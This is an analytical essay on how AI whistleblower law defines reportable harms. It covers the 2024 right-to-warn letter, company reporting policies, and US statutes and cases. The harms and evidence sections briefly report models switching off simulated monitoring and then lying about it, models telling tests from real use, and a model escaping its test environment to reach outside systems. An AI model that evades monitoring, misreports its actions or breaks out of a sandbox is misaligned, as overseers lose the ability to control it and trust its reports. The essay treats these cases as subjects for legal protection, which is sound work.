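# Which AI dangers a right to warn would cover: defining what employees may report

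## The range of AI harms and how whistleblower law decides what may be reported

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger at work. Every such law defines the subjects that a report may be about, and an employee whose warning falls outside the definition can lose her job with no claim under that law. For artificial intelligence, the definition is unsettled. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, June 2024), current and former employees of leading AI companies asked for the freedom, now known as the right to warn, to raise concerns about risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, many of them "not yet regulated". Whether one legal definition could cover so wide a range depends partly on how whistleblower laws define what may be reported and partly on how the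 harms differ.

### How the law protects a report

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant finds that a pressure-relief valve sticks. She tells the plant manager, who does nothing. She then writes to the safety inspectorate, and the company fires her. She has a claim only if her letter was a *protected disclosure*, a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. Whether it was depends largely on the statute's *material scope*, the subjects that a protected disclosure may cover. A sticking valve falls within the material scope of a law on dangerous working conditions, but not that of a law on securities fraud, unless the company had assured its investors that the valves were sound.

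Now suppose that the valve was fine and her pressure gauge was wrong. Most whistleblower laws still protect her if she held a *reasonable belief* in what she reported. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, define the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would have believed the same. The belief must be about something within the law's material scope. Under a law on breaches of regulation, the engineer must reasonably believe that the company broke a regulation, which she may judge poorly even if she is an excellent judge of valves. Under a law on dangers, she must reasonably believe that the valve could hurt someone.

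The last element is the *channel*, meaning who receives the report: the employer, a regulator, a legislature or the public. A law may protect an employee who writes to a regulator but not one who sends the same letter to a newspaper. Ganz and Koch, who want stronger protection on nearly every other point, advise American legislators against protecting disclosure to the public. International standards allow public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, but Ganz and Koch regard protecting it as unprecedented in the United States.

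### Breaches of law and dangers

A *violation-based rule* protects reports of suspected breaches of law, while a *danger-based rule* protects reports of a danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. If a regulation requires a yearly test of the valve and the company skipped it, either rule may protect the engineer. If the valve passed every test the regulations require but still sticks, only a danger-based rule helps her. A violation-based rule also covers some reports that a danger-based rule does not, such as a payroll clerk's report of unlawful deductions that pose no danger to life or health.

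California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations, while federal railroad law protects a worker who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition". LawAI, a research institute that studies the law of advanced AI, offers the railroad wording as a precedent for AI in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*.

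The usual justification for protecting whistleblowers applies best to reports of legal violations. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the public's interest in enforcing the law is strong enough to justify some interference with the freedom of employers and employees to contract as they like. When conduct is illegal, a legislature has already decided that it is wrong, and no court needs to ask how wrong. Under a danger-based rule, the employee, and later a judge, must make that judgement, which is why such rules usually qualify the danger with words like "substantial and specific".

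A whistleblower law that protects only reports of violations does not cover dangers that no law prohibits. Ganz and Koch think this approach fits AI badly, because the risks are new and legislation has not caught up. LawAI gives the example of a company whose own safety tests show that its model, once a user has bypassed its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government, California's general statute does not protect her unless the release broke some law. LawAI wrote this before California passed SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, which now protects some warnings of this kind from some employees. The state can also extend a violation-based rule without amending it. If it requires developers to report certain incidents, an employee can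 then report a developer that fails to do so. But someone has to foresee a problem before the state can create such a duty.

A danger-based rule has its own drawbacks, and LawAI concedes two. A law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would let a company acquire a rival's secrets by hiring away one well-placed employee. If the law also protected publication, a warning about a dangerous capability might show other people how to reproduce it. LawAI proposes allowing reports on a broad range of subjects but limiting who can receive them, so that they go to a government office able to handle secrets. This seems right for protecting secrets, but it doesn't help an employee who can't tell whether her concern counts as a "danger", which depends a good deal on the AI harm she has in mind.

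### Five kinds of harm

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest current catalogue of AI risks, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks by cause and by effect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sets out the classification by effect, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Five groups of harm drawn from this classification cover most of what an employee might want to report about a particular system. They leave out privacy and the social and economic domain, which includes concentration of power, unemployment and the race between companies. Social and economic harms are not minor, but a worker can seldom trace them to something her own employer did.

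*Discrimination* covers AI systems that treat people unequally, often on grounds such as race or gender, as when a hiring model marks down older applicants. It also covers systems that work less well for some groups than for others, such as a diagnostic tool that misses more tumours in darker skin, even if nobody intended it.

*Misinformation and manipulation* range from a model's accidental errors to deliberate propaganda and fraud. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research published before December 2025, describes one in which conversations with an AI system shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversations with other people. The report found little systematic evidence of comparable effects outside the laboratory.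 It also notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins, which makes manipulation harder to define in law.

*Harm to users* means injury to the person using an AI system, for example through bad medical advice, encouragement of dangerous acts, or emotional dependence on a chatbot. In one study cited in a review by Bengio and colleagues, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Some people have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, although investigations into the chatbots' role were still under way when the review appeared.

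*Misuse for weapons or cyberattack* differs from the other groups because an outsider does the harm, with the help of an AI system the developer built and released. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their cyber operations.

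*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's control and cannot readily be brought back under it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A system that escapes its test environment for an afternoon could therefore meet the broader definition but not theirs. They hold that in a severe case, the system would need the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then produced false statements about having done so. The review judged that the AI systems of its day could not bring about the severe scenarios, though this finding can quickly become outdated.

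### Five properties a definition can use

A legislator deciding which of these harms an employee may report has to define them by some feature. A violation-based rule uses *illegality*. A threshold of deaths or dollars measures *severity*, and words such as "foreseeable" refer to *probability*. The *number of events* matters when a statute requires a single incident. The *evidence* an employee could hold affects whether her belief was reasonable. The legal column below describes the general position in the United States.

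| Harm | Already illegal? | Severity at worst | Probability | One event or many? | Evidence an employee could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Often | Lost jobs, loans or care; rarely death | Already happening | Many small ones | Error rates by group |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Fraud is; most false or persuasive speech is not | Large financial loss; damage to elections | Already happening; size of effect uncertain | Many small ones | Persuasion tests; records of abusive accounts |
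| Harm to users | Sometimes | Death, usually one person at a time | Already happening, to a small share of users | Many small ones | Conversation logs; complaints |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | The attack is; releasing the model often is not | Mass death; very large damage | Happening for cyberattack; uncertain for weapons | Either | Results of tests before release |
| Loss of control | Perhaps not until harm follows | Human extinction, in some experts' view | Experts disagree widely | Either | Test transcripts; records of near misses |

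If whistleblower law protects only reports of illegal conduct, discrimination is among the AI harms it covers best, and loss of control is the one it covers least. An employee could report that a hiring model unlawfully rejects older applicants, but not that a model has begun to switch off its monitoring in tests, unless a statute governs how the company responds to that discovery. Loss of control could kill vast numbers of people and still break no law until it happens, when a warning has lost most of its value.

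A test based on severity reverses the order. It excludes almost all discrimination, because discrimination rarely kills anyone, and a threshold high enough to single out catastrophes also excludes most harm to users. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's wording might exclude some large-scale risks too. If one model threatened hundreds of deaths through separate routes and at different times, those deaths might not arise from a "single incident", and the risk might not be reportable as catastrophic.

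The most probable harms are those already happening. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, lists 219 incidents under discrimination and toxic content, though the classification is automatic and provisional, and the number of reports does not measure how often such harms occur. Estimates of harms that have not yet occurred rest on expert judgement alone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about each of the 24 subdomains. According to MIT FutureTech's account of the method, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030, assuming no new safeguards. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Experts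 gave that level an average of at least 10 points in 18 of the 24 subdomains.

These figures deserve some caution. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would put 20 on catastrophe, so an average of 10 could come from a panel in which half the experts had no idea and the other half ruled catastrophe out. The estimates also concern AI worldwide. An employee would have to believe that the model she works on is likely to hurt someone, and the estimates don't show whether it is.

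Harms can be compared by multiplying probability by severity, but only where someone can put numbers on both. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and a chatbot is almost certain to contribute to 100 separate suicides. The expected toll is about 100 deaths in each case, so it is hard to see why the law should protect a warning about the attack but not one about the suicides, as a rule written around a single mass-casualty event does. Other harms can't be compared this way, because people don't agree on how likely loss of control is, or on how many refused loans equal a death.

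Evidence is also easier to gather for some harms than for others. An employee who suspects discrimination can often count how many qualified applicants were rejected in each group. One who fears loss of control is likely to have transcripts of tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weak proof of safety. Bad behaviour is also weak proof of danger if the test was contrived. A law that requires firm evidence will therefore best protect warnings about the harms least likely to kill. Even if the law requires only reasonable belief, an employee with one alarming transcript must still persuade a court that a sensible colleague would have been alarmed by it too.

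## The 2024 letter and company policies: "risk-related concerns" without a definition

The demand for a right to warn grew out of a dispute over contracts at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. If he refused, he stood to lose equity he had already earned, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values at nearly $2 million. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

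On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Whistleblower Network News, eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It asks companies to make promises and does not propose a law.

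### What the letter asks for

The signers name three risks in a single sentence: the "further entrenchment of existing inequalities", manipulation and misinformation, and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They write that the risks "range from" the first "to" the last, so the three read as examples from a range rather than a complete list. The sentence doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or injury to users. The signers surely didn't mean to leave out biological weapons, but a reader has to guess which unnamed harms the range includes.

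The 2024 letter argues for a new right on the grounds that AI companies know things the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep them from speaking out, and ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". This objection to those protections is stronger for loss of control than for discrimination.

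Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, disputed the legal claim. According to Whistleblower Network News, he says that about 45 states, including California, recognise public policy exceptions, which limit an employer's freedom to dismiss staff even when nobody has broken a law. Kohn thinks these should protect someone with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact". That would cover only the most severe risks in the letter, since entrenched inequality is not a catastrophe in the usual sense. He is also predicting what courts would do. Sayidali and colleagues call state law patchy and find that most of it, except New York's, protects only reports of legal violations.

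The letter asks companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They will provide an anonymous process for raising these concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will support open criticism, and let employees raise these concerns with the same recipients and with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
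4. They will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The term "risk-related" appears six times in the principles, but the signers never define it. They set no minimum severity or probability, and they don't explain how much evidence an employee needs or whether she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong.

The limits the signers accept are procedural. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they remain free to go straight to the public. In either case, they should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". These limits are loose because the signers don't explain what makes a process adequate, and they attach the condition about trade secrets to open criticism without repeating it for publishing confidential information.

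Suppose an employee believes that her company's new product will put thousands of clerks out of work and widen the gap between rich and poor regions. She tells the board, a regulator and the independent organisation, and none of them acts. Read literally, the letter would let her publish an internal sales forecast that supports her warning, just as it would let a colleague publish transcripts of a model evading its monitoring, though the signers may not have intended this.

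### Contracts or dangers?

In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the signers for writing about contracts at all. He had expected them to describe bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found people "worried about a piece of paper they signed". He thought they should speak up first and accept the consequences, since people this clever would always find other work.

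The letter contains an answer to this, which is that the agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies themselves. An employee who can't describe a failed safety test without breaching her contract has good reason to address the contract first. Hammond was demanding a lot from people in Kokotajlo's position. The answer is less convincing for dangers that anyone could describe from published research, although a non-disparagement clause can forbid even criticism that reveals no secrets.

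Hammond's complaint is stronger against the letter's vagueness. The signers could have made up a few examples of reportable risks without disclosing anything confidential, and those examples would have shown where they thought the boundary was.

### What companies let their employees report

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and a few months later it published its internal rules on raising concerns.

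OpenAI issued these rules in October 2024 as a three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced them with a much longer one on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a partial policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies, describes it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic also summarises its reporting channels on a public page, last updated in July 2026. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Alibaba Cloud, the wording below comes from a November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

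| Company and text | What an employee may report | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy of October 2024 | On AI safety, "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies" | Only if it breaks company policy |
| OpenAI, policy of January 2026 | A good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm" | Yes |
| Anthropic, anonymous channel | "potential violations of our AI safety commitments" under one named policy | Only if it breaks that policy |
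| xAI, public statement | "imminent threats to public safety", to government agencies | Yes, if the threat is imminent |
| Alibaba Cloud, code of ethics | Violations of law, the code or related company policies | Only if it breaks the code or a policy |

OpenAI's two policies differ more than their titles suggest. The 2024 policy sent concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An engineer who thought a lawful launch was reckless might have had her concern passed to the people planning it. OpenAI promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised "a concern in good faith", which was arguably broader than its list of examples. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises the 2024 policy's "confusing material scope", because employees couldn't tell what would trigger an independent investigation.

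OpenAI's 2026 policy covers nearly the full range of concerns in the letter. Its examples of safety concerns include biased outputs, features that could enable misinformation, and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". It sets no minimum level of harm. To act in good faith, an employee needs only a reasonable belief that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", even if she is not sure that anyone will get hurt.

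OpenAI's handling of reports is less impressive. It investigates misconduct to establish whether someone broke a law or policy, but it gives safety concerns a review that it does not consider "a formal investigation in nature". The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they may conclude that it is a business decision and that the right people are already making it. The engineer worried about the launch now has a promise of protection and a hearing, but she may get much the same answer as before.

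OpenAI has also accepted some of the letter's principles more fully than others. Employees may take concerns to regulators or Congress without telling the company first. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI reported that it had dropped non-disparagement clauses except those that bind both sides. But its policy lists "media leaks" as a form of misconduct, and in the statement announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, subject to the right to make protected disclosures. The policy omits the letter's fourth principle, which would protect employees who publish confidential information as a last resort.

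Anthropic's published policy is a violation-based rule, but it covers violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) rather than of the law. The RSP sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks from its models. Because a legal release could breach the RSP, the rule covers some dangers that a statute limited to illegal conduct would miss. By Anthropic's account, the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research such as AI development. But the company assesses cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under a separate framework, so a warning about either doesn't obviously belong in the anonymous channel. Employees can still use an emergency alert system or a general forum for safety suggestions, and Anthropic promises confidentiality protections there too.

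A rule of this kind also changes whenever the company rewrites the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged the company to restore its commitment to pause development, which version 3.0 had weakened. Once a company deletes a commitment, an employee can no longer report a breach of it, even if the danger it addressed hasn't changed.

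Other companies publish less. In January 2026 AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google and Meta have public codes of conduct with reporting channels, and Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the Future of Life Institute could not find. In a mid-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said it had not published its policy because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". Mistral, a French developer, had published nothing or only fragments by December 2025, according to AIWI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publicise a policy.

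Some of the unpublished policies may be broad. In the November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which subjects their policies explicitly covered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ticked "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies". xAI ticked only violations of law, which is hard to reconcile with its public statement about imminent threats. The answers deserve some suspicion, because OpenAI ticked the broader box while its published policy, the text its employees would have relied on, still described AI safety reports as reports of violations. Outsiders can't check Google DeepMind's answer in the same way because its policy is unpublished.

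This is a good argument for publication, which AIWI has campaigned for since July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, connected the campaign to the 2024 letter. In *AI Companies*, AIWI demands, among other things, a clear scope of "covered wrongdoing", although "wrongdoing" is a poor fit for a danger that breaks no rule. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company.

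### Leaving the term open or defining it

The best reason to leave "risk-related concerns" undefined is that nobody can list every danger in advance. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what protection an employee would have had if she had foreseen this. Her concern would have been risk-related on any reading of the letter. But a law that covered only loss of control, in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues give the term, might not have protected her.

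Terms from older laws may also miss new risks. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that the term "public health" might cover some catastrophes but would less clearly cover AI persuasion and other "exotic" risks.

When a term is left undefined, an employee has to decide whether to speak before anyone tells her what it covers. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. A vague promise of protection could fail for a similar reason, since an employee who can't tell whether it covers her may well stay silent, especially with her equity at stake. Under a voluntary commitment, the company interprets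 the promise, and even an honest manager might see a warning about unemployment as an opinion about the economy rather than a risk-related concern.

Companies have their own reasons to want a clear limit on what employees may report. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A company is unlikely to protect employees who publish confidential information if it can't estimate how much disclosure it is agreeing to.

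OpenAI's 2026 wording is a sensible compromise for internal reports. The definition is broad enough to cover risks nobody foresaw, and the examples give some certainty to an employee whose concern matches one of them. If she reports something outside the definition, the company loses little more than the time spent reading her report. The same wording would be harder to defend for disclosures to the press, which is one reason to consider different definitions for different recipients.

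A company can adopt a broad definition partly because it may never have to defend it in court. AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so, and that standard American employment terms usually let managers dismiss staff at will. OpenAI can therefore promise to protect a report of any "risk of harm" without settling how small a risk counts. But if a statute lets a dismissed employee sue, a judge will eventually have to settle that question when deciding whether the statute covered her warning.

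## Discrimination, misinformation and harm to users under existing US law

Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal law protecting whistleblowers, and that the protections for private-sector workers mostly concern specific kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who wants to warn about a harm that AI is already causing must therefore find a law that the harm violates. She can often find one for discrimination but usually not for misinformation, and for harm to users it depends on the details.

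### Hiring models and Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, or to punish a worker for opposing a practice the Act makes unlawful. Similar federal laws cover age and disability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, protects a worker who reasonably and in good faith believes that the conduct she opposes is unlawful, or would become unlawful if repeated. According to the EEOC, she can object informally and without using the word "discrimination", as long as the circumstances show what she is opposing. She must object in a reasonable manner, which rules out threats of violence. The EEOC applies the same test of manner to complaints made to outsiders or in public, whereas many whistleblower laws have a fixed list of recipients.

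Suppose an AI company uses its own model to sort job applications, and an employee notices that the model rejects women who are as well qualified as the men it accepts. If she complains to her manager, Title VII protects her. The case is harder for an engineer whose company sells a hiring model to other employers, because her company never hires or rejects the applicants itself.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, claiming that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes the court's worry that distinguishing software from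 human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". The ruling let the case continue and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but it gives an engineer at a similar vendor a stronger argument that she is opposing an unlawful practice of her own employer.

An engineer at a company that makes a general-purpose model has a weaker argument. If a customer builds a CV-screening tool on the model, the developer isn't obviously the customer's agent, and the engineer would be opposing the practice of a company she doesn't work for. The EEOC describes protected opposition as opposition to a "perceived unlawful EEO practice", without specifying whose practice it must be. That wording helps her, but a court would have to read Title VII just as broadly.

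Most complaints about hiring models also depend on *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it excludes one group far more than another without a good business reason, even if nobody meant it to. Mobley's case went ahead on this theory for race, disability and age, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. But an April 2025 executive order, cited by Chang (2026) in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directs agencies to give such cases low priority, including those under Title VII.

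An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the conduct remains unlawful and private plaintiffs can still sue over it. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases of this kind, but more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The change may matter more to a whistleblower than to Mobley. The EEOC regards a belief as reasonable if it matches the agency's interpretation of the law, even where some courts disagree. The agency once had guidance on how AI hiring tools could violate Title VII, and relied on it when supporting Mobley. Bloomberg's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the guidance. An engineer who makes the same argument today no longer has that guidance as evidence that her belief was reasonable.

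Whether an engineer can call a pattern of rejecting older applicants unlawful may depend on where she works. Chang notes that the court in Mobley's case allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. According to the trade publication HR Dive, Workday has argued that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits ruled the other way. An engineer in Chicago, which is in the Seventh Circuit, would find it harder to call the pattern unlawful than one in San Francisco.

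### California's section 1102.5

Title VII concerns employment, so it doesn't protect an employee who reports that a diagnostic tool misses tumours in darker skin. California's Labor Code section 1102.5 is much broader. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She is protected even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters for safety staff. She can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the violation. The section doesn't list the press, and it doesn't stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets.

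In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, a California appeal court held that the section also protects reports of unlawful acts by third parties such as contractors, according to *Court Extends California Whistleblower Protection To Third Party Violations* (2013). The court didn't mention customers, but the section's wording doesn't exclude them, so the engineer whose customer builds a discriminatory screening tool is better protected in California than under Title VII alone.

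A lawsuit against xAI shows how many laws an employee may need to draw on. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which gives only Kim's side of the dispute, alleges that he found systematic bias against certain racial groups and sent a report on it to xAI's legal department. It says he also warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. It alleges that his supervisor told him the safety project was "not working out", then dismissed him in the week he planned to demonstrate his findings.

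Kim's warnings were mostly about danger and bias, so his lawyers had to match them to laws that xAI might have broken. For weapons, they cite a federal statute and argue that Grok would be giving instructions to users who xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. A company can usually deny knowing this about members of the public. For bias, they cite a provision of California's Government Code under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the development or use of AI. The word "should" makes this look more like a principle than a prohibition. The lawyers also rely on the provision for a separate claim that the dismissal violated public policy.

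The consumer-protection argument is more promising. Kim believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. If so, that would fall under California's ban on businesses misleading consumers about what they sell, even if no law forbids a biased chatbot.

### Why misinformation usually breaks no law

In the United States, a statement isn't illegal merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. Congress and the states can still punish some falsehoods, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but these all require more than a false statement. A chatbot that convinces a million people that a safe vaccine is dangerous has probably not defrauded any of them. Propaganda can also consist entirely of true statements.

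Most misinformation breaks no law, so an employee who has measured how often her company's model misleads people about an election may have excellent evidence of harm and still nothing that section 1102.5 covers. This problem doesn't depend on whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Free speech matters here mainly because it makes a law against misinformation hard to write.

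### Frances Haugen and the securities route

Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left Facebook in May 2021, found a way around this problem. She told the Senate that the company's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy" (Hendrix 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). None of these harms is an obvious breach of law, but her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had violated securities law by misleading investors about them (CBS News, *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*). The complaints were based on tens of thousands of internal documents that Haugen had copied.

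The complaint about how Facebook ranked posts shows how the method works. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that provoked comments and shares, and told investors that it was putting friends and family first and trying to reduce divisive content. Its own researchers found that the change made outrage and misinformation more likely to spread. They projected that dropping the new ranking would cut misinformation by 30 to 50 per cent, according to Just Security, but the company kept the ranking. Spreading misinformation was lawful, but telling investors something that the company knew to be untrue might not have been.

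A false statement breaks securities law only if it is *material*, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook's statements about teenagers' mental health met this test. They said that if parents and teenagers knew the truth, some would stop using its platforms and advertising revenue would fall. They also said that some investors would refuse to hold the shares on ethical grounds, and others would fear new regulation. Under this test, the teenagers' suffering matters only through its effect on investors, so even a severe harm may never become material if it leaves revenue and reputation intact.

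Showing that a statement was false can also be difficult. Haugen's lawyers contrasted Facebook's claim that it proactively removed over 90 per cent of "identified" hate speech with internal records suggesting that it removed as little as 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. Both figures could be true, because the first covers only the hate speech that Facebook identified. Just Security acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare because they are framed differently. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had testified that he did not believe his platform harmed children, and it's harder to prove that someone lied about a belief than about a number. Instagram replied that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who were already struggling said more often that the app helped than that it made things worse.

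The securities route therefore works badly against a candid company. If an AI developer publishes a report admitting that its model often gives false medical answers, it has told investors the truth, and an employee who thinks the answers are hurting people has no misleading statement to report. To use this route, the employee must also know what the company told investors, which an engineer may never have had reason to find out.

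Private companies present a larger obstacle. Haugen's lawyer based his argument on Facebook's duties "as a publicly traded company", which must not lie to investors or withhold material information from them. A private company must not defraud buyers of its shares either, but it doesn't have to publish regular reports to the market, so its employees have fewer public statements to compare with what they know. As of April 2026, OpenAI had not listed its shares but was considering doing so within the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). If it does, its employees will find it easier to challenge misleading claims about ChatGPT, though listing won't change how dangerous the chatbot is.

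Even if a company is listed, the SEC can decide not to investigate a whistleblower's complaint, though it must review it. It can also share the information with other federal and state agencies, some of which may be better suited to judging social harm. In 2022 Haugen's lawyers used the same method for misinformation about climate change and covid-19. Legal experts called it "creative", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook Misled Investors About Climate*. An employee deciding whether to risk her job would probably prefer a law that covers her concern directly.

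Kim's consumer-protection argument is similar, but it concerns misled customers instead of misled investors and has the advantage of working against private companies. California's SB 53 has since applied the idea directly to AI by barring the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In all three cases, the employee can report the false statement more easily than the danger it conceals.

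### The "adult mode" dismissal

In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would produce erotica for verified adults. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that her concerns included the safeguards against child exploitation and the risk to teenagers. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the release, according to Thubron in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

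OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. In a statement quoted in a Wall Street Journal report republished by The Currency, she called the allegation "absolutely false" but didn't accuse OpenAI of retaliation. OpenAI praised her contributions and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliatory, and the published accounts don't establish whether she or OpenAI is right.

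If OpenAI had dismissed her for her warning, Title VII would not have protected her, because adult mode is a product rather than an employment practice. Securities law would have been difficult to use because OpenAI was private. The remaining option is section 1102.5, assuming California law governed her employment, and it would apply differently to different parts of her concern.

Erotica for adults is generally lawful in the United States, so a warning that adult mode would be bad for its adult users doesn't fit the section, even if correct. Child sexual abuse material is a federal crime, so if she had evidence that OpenAI's systems were producing it, a report to a superior or the police would be well within the section. But if she had no such evidence and only thought the safeguards were too weak, she was predicting a crime.

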